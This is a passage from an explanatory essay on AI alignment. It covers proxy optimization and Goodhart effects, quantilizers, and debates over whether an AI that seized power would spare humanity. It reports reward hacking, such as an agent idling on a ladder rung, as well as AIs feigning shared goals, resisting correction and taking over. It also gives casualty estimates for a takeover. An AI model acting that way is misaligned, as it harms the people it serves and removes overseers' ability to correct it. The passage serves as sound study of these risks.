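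A commenter pointed out that this argument relies on the AI's intelligence, although the plan seemed to produce the utility function separately and then hand it to the AI. Armstrong explained that the AI would receive the definition of the ideal synthesis and approximate it. The makers would then have to get the AI to aim at that definition, which is the problem of inner alignment again. The argument also covers only failures that people would recognize from a description, and the headset may not be one of them, since relatives might well approve of it.

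There is little evidence that the plan produces adequate results, and most of it is worked examples. When Armstrong tried the method by hand on his own taste in *Star Wars* films, he found no single clear outcome. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people have trouble using a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and don't notice. An AI that relied on their answers would copy the mistake. Armstrong gave the plan a bit more than a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of containing ideas useful to other methods.

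It is also unclear what would count as success. Another commenter argued that once someone has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. Armstrong accepts that his method constructs a utility function rather than discovering one, and asks only that the result be adequate and avoid disaster. By that standard, the choice of method mattered little in the nurse's case when the only options were the lounge and the two walks, since she could defend any of them, but it mattered much more once the headset became an option, because a small change in how the AI extended one concept could keep the resident indoors for the rest of her life.

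## What happens when a partly correct goal is pursued hard

A system that chose evenings at random would seldom put the resident in the headset. The AI does so because it looks for the highest total, and a small error in one concept is enough to give the headset that total. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of how much value is lost this way. The loss depends on the kind of error in the proxy and on how hard the system pursues the proxy.

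### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. Later writers call such a goal a *subset proxy*.

Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of these four scores. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose, with an invented starting point, that the site begins with little revenue and a happy community, and that no score can fall below 0:

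| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true value rises at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement and could easily improve them. Then it falls below where it started. The proxy rises throughout, so the system's score can't be used to decide when to stop.

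The general theorem has a short proof. Suppose the system settled on a final state with some diversity left. It could still raise its score by giving up a little diversity and shifting the freed attention to revenue, so that state wouldn't be final. The same argument applies to every omitted feature, so if the system settles on a final state, each of them must be at its lowest possible level.

This argument assumes that the proxy always rises with each feature it mentions, that the machine eventually reaches the highest possible proxy score, and that every feature uses up some of the same limited resources. The assumption about resources matters most. In the care home, a system that maximized the residents' health would have to feed them well even if its makers had never mentioned food, because cutting the food would make them ill. Some omitted values would survive because they support the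 listed ones. Others, such as the resident's walks after supper, compete with the listed values because they take staff time and carry safety risks, and the theorem applies to these.

An omitted feature can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two further conditions. The first, which they call compactness, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

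### Better or worse than today

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth thinks these conditions miss the point. In his example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true value is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing x gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

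The world's value falls from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain why the proxy does harm only in the first. The theorem requires that beauty can fall much lower. If it could fall to −10, for example, the final value would be about −5.7 from either start.

Neth also objects that compactness can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. But such a limit wouldn't fix the proxy. If we rescaled all the values in his example to between 0 and 1 and kept their order, maximizing happiness would still lead from (3, 3) to the same worse corner.

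He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

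Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Maximizing the proxy always loses about 2.4 compared with the best possible state. If people could measure beauty and maximize the true value while losing less than that, doing so would be worthwhile.

These conditions assume less about human values than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on a ranking, which may be incomplete. The son who can't rank the locked-door years against the garden years could still judge that a home with no freedom would be worse than the present one.

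Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it stipulates that losing the omitted feature would make things worse than they are now. The theorem adds that a system pursuing the proxy hard enough will lose that feature. Whether the loss would leave people worse off than they are today has to be judged for each omission, and the answer is different for music and for being awake. Because the comparison is with today, a crude goal does the most damage where things are already going fairly well. In a home where residents fell every day and had no freedom to lose, a system designed only to prevent falls could be a great improvement.

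### Weighing things wrongly

A subset proxy loses some of the complexity of human values, but a goal could also keep all of that complexity and settle the conflicts between values badly. Cross and colleagues call this a *tradeoff proxy*. It rises with everything people care about, but trades one thing for another at different rates than people would.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the two errors. The residents' freedom is a and their safety is b. Neither can be below 0, and a² + b² can be at most 100. The true value is 2a + b.

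| Goal the system maximizes | Freedom (a) | Safety (b) | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (correct) | 8.94 | 4.47 | 22.4 | 100% |
| a + 2b (weights reversed) | 4.47 | 8.94 | 17.9 | 80% |
| b only | 0 | 10 | 10 | 45% |
| a only | 10 | 0 | 20 | 89% |

Omitting a value is not always worse than giving it the wrong weight. Reversing the weights loses much less value than omitting freedom, but omitting safety loses even less, because safety matters less here and a system that pursues only freedom still gets most of the value.

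The result also depends on the shape of the limit. This one is curved, so the last bit of safety requires giving up a great deal of freedom, and even a system that overvalues safety keeps some freedom. If the limit were a straight line, with a + b at most 10, each unit of safety would require giving up one unit of freedom. The system with reversed weights would then produce only safety and get 50% of the best value, the same as a system that gave freedom no weight.

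Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every state in which nobody could increase one valued thing without reducing another, some tradeoff proxy leads to that state, at least when the set of possible states is bounded. In their example, a restaurant's AI has a goal that always counts both serving more meals and satisfying customers as good. One version of this goal would still lead the AI to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

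A tradeoff proxy rules out pure waste. With the curved limit, no such proxy would leave the residents with neither freedom nor safety, and the worst outcome is the 45% that comes from pursuing safety alone. A tradeoff proxy can bring about the worst possible state only if that state is neither better all round nor worse all round than any other. Cross and colleagues consider worlds with such a state rather unnatural, along with worlds in which every tradeoff proxy is safe.

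### One wrong entry

A goal can also be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in one place. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction:

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

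The AI agrees with people about three of the four states. If it set the switches at random, the trains would crash a quarter of the time, but because it chooses the state it values most, they always crash.

The researchers call a goal catastrophic if pursuing it to the limit leads to the worst possible state, whatever search method the AI uses. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a goal can be catastrophic because it assigns the wrong value to a single state. A world of twenty on/off switches has 1,048,576 states, and testers would have to rule out an error in each. If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic goal must also assign the wrong value to all of those. If ten out of 100 states are perfect, the goal would need at least eleven errors, provided people's values distinguish at least three levels.

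In a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of many atoms, no test of this kind is strict enough. Testers could require the AI's values to match people's within a tiny margin in all but a tiny share of sampled states. Some catastrophic goal would still pass, however small they made the margin and the share. The proof constructs such a goal by taking human values and adding a very narrow spike in value at the worst state. Random sampling would almost never land on the spike, but a system searching for the highest value would go straight to it.

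As Cross and colleagues stress, the theorem shows that such goals exist but not how likely they are. They call the goal with the spike unnatural and expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger requires knowing which goals training tends to produce. Training may favor simple goals, but how simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes.

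The problem would disappear if the proxy were accurate enough on every available plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the proxy misjudges each plan by at most ε, maximizing it loses at most 2ε, because the proxy may overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best plan by ε. An AI whose values were within 0.05 of people's for all four settings of the switches could lose at most 0.1, and would never crash the trains. But tests show how accurate a goal is only on the plans that people tried, and a hard search is likely to end at a plan that nobody tried.

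### Mistaking a step for the goal

Some errors arise because people's choices reflect their plans as well as their values. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes the person enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, even if the person would have been happier with healthier ice cream.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slight confusion of means with ends can produce the worst possible result. Its model has three situations: an ordinary one worth 0, an unpleasant step worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, the system returns to the ordinary situation and usually has to wait a long time for another chance.

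Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the ordinary situation is 1% per turn. A full cycle takes 102 turns on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per turn. Now suppose the proxy values the unpleasant step at 5 because people were pleased to see progress. By the proxy, a system gets 5 per turn if it stays at the step forever, but only about 1.03 if it completes the cycle. So it stays, and the true result is −1 per turn, the lowest possible. Any proxy value for the step above about 1, only 1% of the goal's value, would have the same effect.

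According to Marklund and colleagues, a situation is vulnerable when the real goal can't be reached often and a step toward it is worth little in itself but can be repeated freely. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an AI had to use a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward gave it credit for being close to success, and finishing the level would have ended the game, so it stood on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists ask these patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value these exercises could repeat the one-minute version forever, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

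Standard reward learning is prone to this mistake. If people compare two single steps and choose the one with better prospects, a method that treats their choices as judgments of the steps alone will learn the prospects as if they were the reward. Comparing longer sequences of steps produces a mixture of prospects and reward. The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-situation model, so the therapist example is only an analogy. The provider would also notice that patients weren't getting better and correct the reward, though the system might then get stuck on a different step.

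In this kind of failure, the proxy may include everything people value, but it also values something they want only as a means to something else. The makers of the care home's system could easily make this mistake by rewarding calls to a nurse, which are useful when a resident is in trouble. A system that valued the calls themselves could get more of them by prolonging the trouble.

### Is value fragile?

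Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts Yudkowsky's claim that a slightly wrong copy of human values could lose everything.

She expects learned values to be close to ours, just as a machine learning system's model of a face is imperfect but its output usually looks very much like a face. The usual examples involve a different kind of error, in which someone writes down a list of values and forgets consciousness or boredom, like a person who describes a face and forgets the nostrils. She thinks we might recognize the future that learned values produce as a wonderful one, if perhaps not the best we could have imagined.

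John Wentworth replied that "close" has no fixed meaning. Two goals that a neural network represents as nearly the same could have very different results for people, and nobody knows how to write down the human sense of similarity. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah answered that machine learning is good at learning such similarities. He argued that simple mathematical rules for recognizing speech or images would be fragile too, but learned systems handle both. Wentworth agreed that a model with rich enough data would probably learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but didn't expect the same for values, since people disagree even about what values are.

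Their remaining disagreement was about what safety research is for. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to check. Wentworth compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge, which an engineer wouldn't do just because earlier bridges had stood up. Wentworth seems right about the standard of proof we should want, but that doesn't make Shah's prediction less likely to be true.

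Another commenter proposed testing Grace's analogy by finding the image that a classifier considers most catlike and seeing whether it looks like a cat. When researchers search only for the image that most strongly activates part of a network, they tend to get noise and strange patterns. A program that draws convincing faces usually produces typical ones, without searching for the image with the highest face score. Grace's analogy is therefore more reassuring about systems that aim for something typical of what people value than about systems that look for the most extreme case.

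The search doesn't always go wrong. The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested gave their highest scores for "the greatest thing ever" to sensible words like "Love" and "Freedom". But the search covered at most a few hundred thousand words. A system that plans a person's life has far more options, most of them unlike anything in its training data.

In unfamiliar cases, there may also be no settled human judgment for the system to learn. One commenter asked how an AI that learned from ordinary examples would judge whether creating more happy people makes the world better. Its designers might have to add their own assumption, and many people could find the result terrible. Shah replied that he didn't want an AI to guess human values and then maximize the guess. He would rather have one that tries to help, as a personal assistant does without a theory of their employer's values.

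Grace's other doubt was about power. If an AI took over the world suddenly, its errors could become permanent, but people could keep correcting an AI that gradually became part of the world's systems. The outcome would then depend on whether they corrected it faster than its influence grew. Corporations and political processes already pursue goals that don't match human values very well, and laws and social pressure keep them more or less in check.

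Some of her readers thought these checks work mainly because no company or government is much more powerful than all the others combined. Another reader objected that her argument covers an AI that training has given a roughly correct goal, but not one that only pretends to share our goal. Training puts no pressure on such an AI's real goal to stay close to ours, so that goal could be completely wrong, and the AI would have a reason to obstruct correction.

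Alex Turner thought most of this debate conflated several questions. He argued that fragility measures how sensitive the outcome is to a change in a system's values, so the answer depends on which change we consider, such as forgetting a value in a written list or using a slightly different training run, and on everything else that shapes the outcome. The same flawed goal may be disastrous in a system that maximizes it but tolerable in one that searches less hard. The outcome also depends on who else has power. Social media algorithms, for instance, would have done less damage in a society that already managed such systems well.

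The mathematical results support Turner's view. Reversing the weights on freedom and safety caused a 20% loss with a curved limit and a 50% loss with a straight one. Maximizing happiness did harm from one starting point and a little good from another. In reply, Wentworth suggested that we could ask which changes in the world people care about and whether the AI can make them. A care-home system that controlled only the heating could have a badly inaccurate model of freedom without anyone noticing.

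### Changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change any feature that its goal doesn't mention. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the machine would have to keep a long list of things unchanged that nobody has written down, and it could improve the world only with resources that weren't already in use. On the website, it could do nothing, because the starting scores use up the whole limit.

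The other is to keep changing the goal. At each moment, people name the features that would return the most value for a little more of the limited resources. At the website's starting point, the return on revenue and engagement is seven times that on diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is exactly right at first. It stops being right when all four scores reach 5, and the designers should then switch the system off or give it a new goal.

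The machine must not waste resources, or it could wreck diversity for a negligible gain in revenue before anyone reacted. If people can't rely on it to avoid waste, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off at once. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and let them change its goal. Combining both remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If the goal always covers the features with the highest and lowest returns, and the machine holds everything else fixed, the process reaches the best possible state, provided the value and resource functions have the right curvature.

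Neth objects that this remedy requires people to measure every feature and its effect on the true value, but people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. Using several proxies at once helps only if they don't all omit the same thing. He also considers giving the AI no explicit goal and requiring only that its preferences be consistent. Consistent preferences amount to maximizing some utility function, and maximizing that function could lead the AI to kill everyone.

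### Stopping in time

Neth is more hopeful about a modest strategy in which people let the system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling, not measure it exactly.

Even that can be difficult. If a care-home system locked the doors, falls would decrease within a week, but the residents' legs would weaken over months. By the time anyone noticed, the cause might be hard to separate from age or a bad winter. Watching the proxy wouldn't help, because the true value can start to fall while the proxy is still rising, as it did on the website. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends a separate source of evidence about quality that the system isn't optimizing. In the care home, a visitor could talk to the residents and give an opinion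 that is never used to train the system.

The system also has to let people stop it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong optimization tends to favor resistance to human control, because that control rules out some of the highest-scoring actions. If so, stopping is least reliable for strong optimizers, which are the systems that most need it.

### Searching less hard

People could instead limit the search from the start. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why this might help. A chatbot has three possible answers. It gives a good one (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant trait, such as flattery. The bad answer is flattering enough to get a reward of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for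 the mediocre one.

Suppose the chatbot writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The averages are then:

| Answers written | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A few attempts help because they mostly replace mediocre answers with good ones, but with a hundred attempts, the bad answer nearly always appears and is chosen.

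Cross and colleagues suggest building *quantilizers*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed as an alternative to maximizers. A quantilizer ranks its ordinary actions by the proxy and picks one at random from a top share of them. If the chatbot picked from the top half, it would give the good answer 96% of the time and the bad one 4% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88. If it picked from the top 2%, it would always give the bad one. Choosing the right share requires some idea of how common the bad actions are.

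Quantilizers have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the proxy. A system that picks from the top tenth of actions can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it was before. This is reassuring if the ordinary actions are safe and disasters among them are extremely rare. It is less reassuring if the system makes millions of choices, or if an action that looks ordinary is dangerous when a powerful system repeats it.

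*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about capability. It considers an AI with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. A robot that moved at random would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world. Under the paper's conditions, making the goal safe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want, but limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces something valuable. The paper proves that a right amount exists, but developers would still have to find it for a real system before they go past it.

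Any such limit also removes some of the benefits people hoped to get from a powerful AI. A care-home quantilizer would choose among the kinds of evening nurses already arrange, so it would be unlikely to keep a resident in a headset for the rest of her life, and just as unlikely to find a way for her to walk in the garden alone without falling.

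## Whether a small concern for humans would be enough

Suppose people fail to stop or limit an AI with a badly wrong goal, and it ends up with nearly all the power in the world. It might still care about people a little, as one of its many goals. If it could use the resources of billions of stars, it would need only a tiny fraction of them to look after everyone on Earth, so some researchers think a tiny concern could be enough. Whether it would be depends on the outcome people want:

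- *Survival*: most people now alive stay alive.
- *A good life*: those people live well by their own standards.
- *Control*: people go on deciding their own future, including what AI systems may do.
- *The best future*: the world achieves most of the value it could have achieved.

A care home resident who is warm, well fed and locked indoors survives and perhaps has a fairly good life, but has no control.

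### The price of sparing people

An advanced AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap to keep Earth lit would mean giving up about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault wouldn't give someone $77 just because he could afford it.

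The comparison with Arnault shows that being able to give something up easily isn't a reason to give it. It is weaker evidence that a rich agent would give nothing. Arnault has good reason to turn down strangers, because giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost over $600 billion, but humanity would be making only one request of an AI.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects an AI that didn't care about people to kill them as a side effect of rapid industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. He estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and that the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If it kept only software copies of their brains, it might lose about a trillionth.

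The AI might also kill people because they were a threat. A commenter on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks this is plausible for a weak AI, since killing them might be the easiest way to win a conflict. But even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. With so little at stake for the AI's other goals, even a tiny preference about people could decide what happened to them.

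### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, made the case for a small concern in a long exchange with Soares. He uses "kindness" in a narrow sense, to mean caring that whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want. His argument has five premises:

- Humans have some of this kindness. They kill cows when it serves their purposes, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons, and Christiano thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on what weaker creatures want.
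- Humans are the only intelligent minds we have been able to observe. It would be odd to be 90% sure, as he took Soares and Yudkowsky to be, that an AI's kindness would be a million times smaller than ours.
- A mind with many messy drives has many chances to end up with a kind one, and so small a drive costs so little that selection would hardly act against it.
- AI systems learn by imitating humans, who are known to be kind, and developers reward them for being kind or at least seeming so.
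- A trillionth of a vast civilization's resources would be enough to give everyone now alive a good life.

If these premises are true, a powerful AI might well let people survive and live good lives. Christiano doesn't claim that people would keep control or get the best future. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, because a slightly kind AI might still kill them in a war, fail to coordinate with other AIs, or have other preferences about humans that outweighed its kindness.

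Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors had to trade favors, weren't clever enough to track favors and kinship exactly, and used empathy to predict one another. He thinks an AI with a different history would be very unlikely to develop the same kindness. Christiano answered that if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably had accidents of their own. The more small causes there are, the more they average out, and the less likely humans are to be an extreme case. He accepted that such considerations might lower the chance of a kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but not to almost zero.

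This is a good answer to someone who is nearly certain that AI systems will be indifferent to us. But one species is too little evidence to support much confidence that they will be kind. Christiano also found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human drives before humans were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't help them, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they get smarter. If kindness often reduced an AI's reward during that training, it would eventually disappear. Competition could later have the same effect, because AIs that used no resources to help humans might outgrow those that did, unless they all agreed to stop competing.

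### What a small weight buys

Even an AI that definitely cares about people may give them nothing. The following calculation is an invented illustration, and neither Christiano nor Soares uses it. An AI gives people a share h of its resources and spends the remaining 1 − h on everything else it wants. It puts a weight e on people and 1 − e on the rest. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, the AI chooses h to maximize:

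e × log(h) + (1 − e) × log(1 − h)

At the best division, giving people a little more gains as much value as it loses elsewhere. If e is the weight on people and h is their share, this means e/h = (1 − e)/(1 − h), so h = e, and people get a share equal to their weight.

If returns are linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much, the AI maximizes e × h + (1 − e) × (1 − h) instead. Each unit it moves to people gains e and loses 1 − e. People therefore get nothing if their weight is below one half. The table adds an intermediate case, in which value grows with the square root of resources:

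| Weight on people | Share with logarithmic returns | Share with square-root returns | Share with linear returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | about 1 in a trillion | 0 |

One commenter objected to relying on tiny amounts of kindness because someone who puts a millionth of their concern on a flower will still pave it over if they want a parking lot there slightly more. Whether they pave everything depends on how much each additional parking lot is worth to them. Suppose this person owns ten million plots of land. With logarithmic returns, they leave ten plots for flowers, because one more parking lot would add very little to the millions they have. With linear returns, the last parking lot is worth as much as the first, so they pave every plot.

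Greenblatt replied to a similar objection that he meant a kind of concern that would make an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people, however many resources it had. He agreed that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare anyone, because people would be using matter that it could arrange better. But humans often care about more than that. Even fairly utilitarian people, he argued, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

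An AI with linear returns might also spare people if it cared about the people themselves, not about how many resources they had. A reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, so it would accept a short delay to keep them alive. It wouldn't give them a star of their own, because what people did with a star would be worth only 10 points to it. The reader gave this sort of outcome only about a 1% chance, and thought that training that could produce such a precise concern would probably have prevented the takeover.

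### The right kind of concern

Soares grants Christiano's conclusion only for an AI that satisfies the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. If such an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on doing so, he says, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI would satisfy those preferences in the right way.

An AI could, for example, satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, but perhaps only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. It could judge what people prefer by what they say, what they do, or what they would want after long reflection. Soares asks what such an AI would do with a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow older.

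He also doubts that humans have the kindness Christiano describes. He says he might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become creatures that understood friendship. An agent may reject an option that takes few resources if it prefers another that takes the same amount. Likewise, an AI might give people their full share in the calculation but use it to turn them into something it liked more.

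Christiano thought this misdescribed how ordinary people help. If they try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, they try something else. That requires some respect for the creatures' autonomy, but not a complete theory of what they would want on reflection. Soares replied that people might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies and the power to commit themselves permanently. Another participant, Oliver Habryka, expected an AI's idea of kindness to break down as the AI learned more, much as Byrnes's concept of flourishing might. The idea would eventually have as little to do with living people as modern values have to do with ancient gods.

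Christiano has the better case on survival, because almost any way of consulting people would show that they don't want to die. During the exchange, Soares came to think an AI was somewhat more likely to keep people alive and alter them. Soares's objection is harder to answer on whether people would have good lives. The AI would decide which questions to ask and whose answers counted, and people couldn't correct it if it chose badly, a problem Christiano's argument doesn't solve.

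### One preference among millions

Yudkowsky and Soares take the objection further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubt that an AI would adopt preferences just because its training data mention them, but suppose for the sake of argument that it does, and that one of its millions or billions of preferences is for "free people getting what they want".

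Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's other preferences to distort a small concern for humans. Many people want to preserve nature, but given enough power, they might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anesthetize animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might make similar improvements to them. It might also hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many forms slight concern could take, not as predictions.

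Yudkowsky and Soares concede that developers wouldn't have to put every human value into an AI separately if they could get it to care about what people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. The large number of human values would then not be an obstacle in itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares think today's training methods are far too crude to give an AI that goal.

Impurity is a bigger problem for Christiano's argument than complexity is. An AI that satisfied all of people's apparent preferences would also satisfy their spite and their desire for revenge, which they might otherwise have outgrown. The AI could also be spiteful itself. If training copies many human drives in tiny amounts, it may copy the wish to punish people along with the wish to help them. With logarithmic returns, an AI that gave each of these wishes a millionth of its concern would devote equal resources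 to helping people and to punishing them, and a millionth of an enormous economy could cause a great deal of suffering.

Christiano set spite aside because he was arguing only against the claim that an AI would be too indifferent to spare us. Developers also reward kindness and discourage spite, so the two drives probably wouldn't be equally strong. But the argument that a tiny drive is enough applies to spite as well as kindness.

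Greenblatt includes such motives in his estimates, which he describes as very speculative. He thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI with all the power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The AI might care about people itself, or others, such as aliens it met later, might reward it for sparing them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs, or never got around to such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He gives an 8% chance that an AI would want to do something to people that killed many of them, and he also expects deaths during the takeover itself. He estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He says that even if everyone survived, people would have lost control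 and the future would probably be much less good.

### Refusing to take over

Christiano and Soares were discussing an AI that already had all the power. Carlsmith is more interested in whether an AI's motives could stop it from seizing power, which would take a different kind of concern for humans. That concern, together with the AI's other motives and its fear of failing, would only have to outweigh what the AI expected to gain from a takeover. It wouldn't have to make the AI give humans a share of the universe.

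Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with a huge mixture of preferences will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that such an AI may still decide against seeking power if it also strongly dislikes deceiving or disobeying people and every available route to power involves one or the other.

These restraining motives might not have to match human ones exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but not in every conceivable case. The AI would still refuse to lie to gain power as long as schmonesty also ruled out that lie. Two honest people would also disagree about some bizarre cases, and we can reasonably trust both in most situations.

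Carlsmith suspects that small errors matter less in an AI's restraining motives, because these motives work by ruling out actions. An honest person, for example, rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. The theorems on omitted values, by contrast, are about goals that a system pursues as far as it can. Carlsmith says he has seen no comparable argument that a slight change to an AI's restraining motives would probably lead it to seize power. He has no proof that it wouldn't, and he would like to see more rigorous work on the question.

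He also describes two main ways the restraint could fail. An AI that refused to lie might find a way to gain power without lying. And a prohibition might be too weak to hold when the stakes were high, or so strong that the AI became too cautious to be useful. Both problems get worse as takeover gets easier. An AI that would get 99% of what it wants in a world that people control might still take over just for the last 1%, if it could do so safely and without doing anything it disliked. An AI with exactly the right values might take over for the same reason. Carlsmith therefore places most of his hope in systems of intermediate ability, which people can still restrict and test. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than humans.

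If Carlsmith's approach worked, people would keep control, which Christiano's argument doesn't provide for. Whether they then had good lives or achieved the best future would depend on how they used that control.

### Dividing the power

Many people worry less about slightly wrong values when several agents share power, even if none of them has exactly the right values. Carlsmith has looked for a strong reason for this and hasn't found one. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples and a third wants thumbtacks, they could divide the universe and fill it with all three, which would be no better for people than paperclips alone. Having more agents does make it more likely that one of them has good values. Perhaps rivals would also stop one another from pursuing their goals to extremes, but Carlsmith couldn't think of a convincing example.

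Sharing power could help more reliably by changing what each side stands to lose. An AI whose values differ from ours might expect a world run by humans to be worthless to it, just as we fear that a world run by the AI would be worthless to us. If people could credibly promise it a reasonable share, it would have less to gain from a takeover. Keeping the promise would take few resources if the AI's wants had strongly diminishing returns, so that a small amount gave it, for example, 99% of the value it could ever have. If its returns were linear, a small share would hardly reduce its reasons to fight for the rest.

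### Trading toward the best future

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, considers the most ambitious outcome, a "mostly-great" future that achieves most of the value possible. Forethought assumes that few kinds of future would qualify. It doubts that most people would come to agree on the right values and act on them, even with superintelligent advisers, but it is more hopeful that a minority would do so and then trade with everyone else.

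Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a few want the universe to contain as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted. Groups might also find one use of resources that serves two sets of values, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

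This could work even if people with the right values held only about a millionth of all power, but Forethought attaches several conditions:

- The groups must want things that are compatible. Two groups with linear returns that each want every galaxy for a different purpose have little to offer each other. Similarly, people who worship different gods may gain less from a bargain with each other than either would gain from one with an environmentalist.
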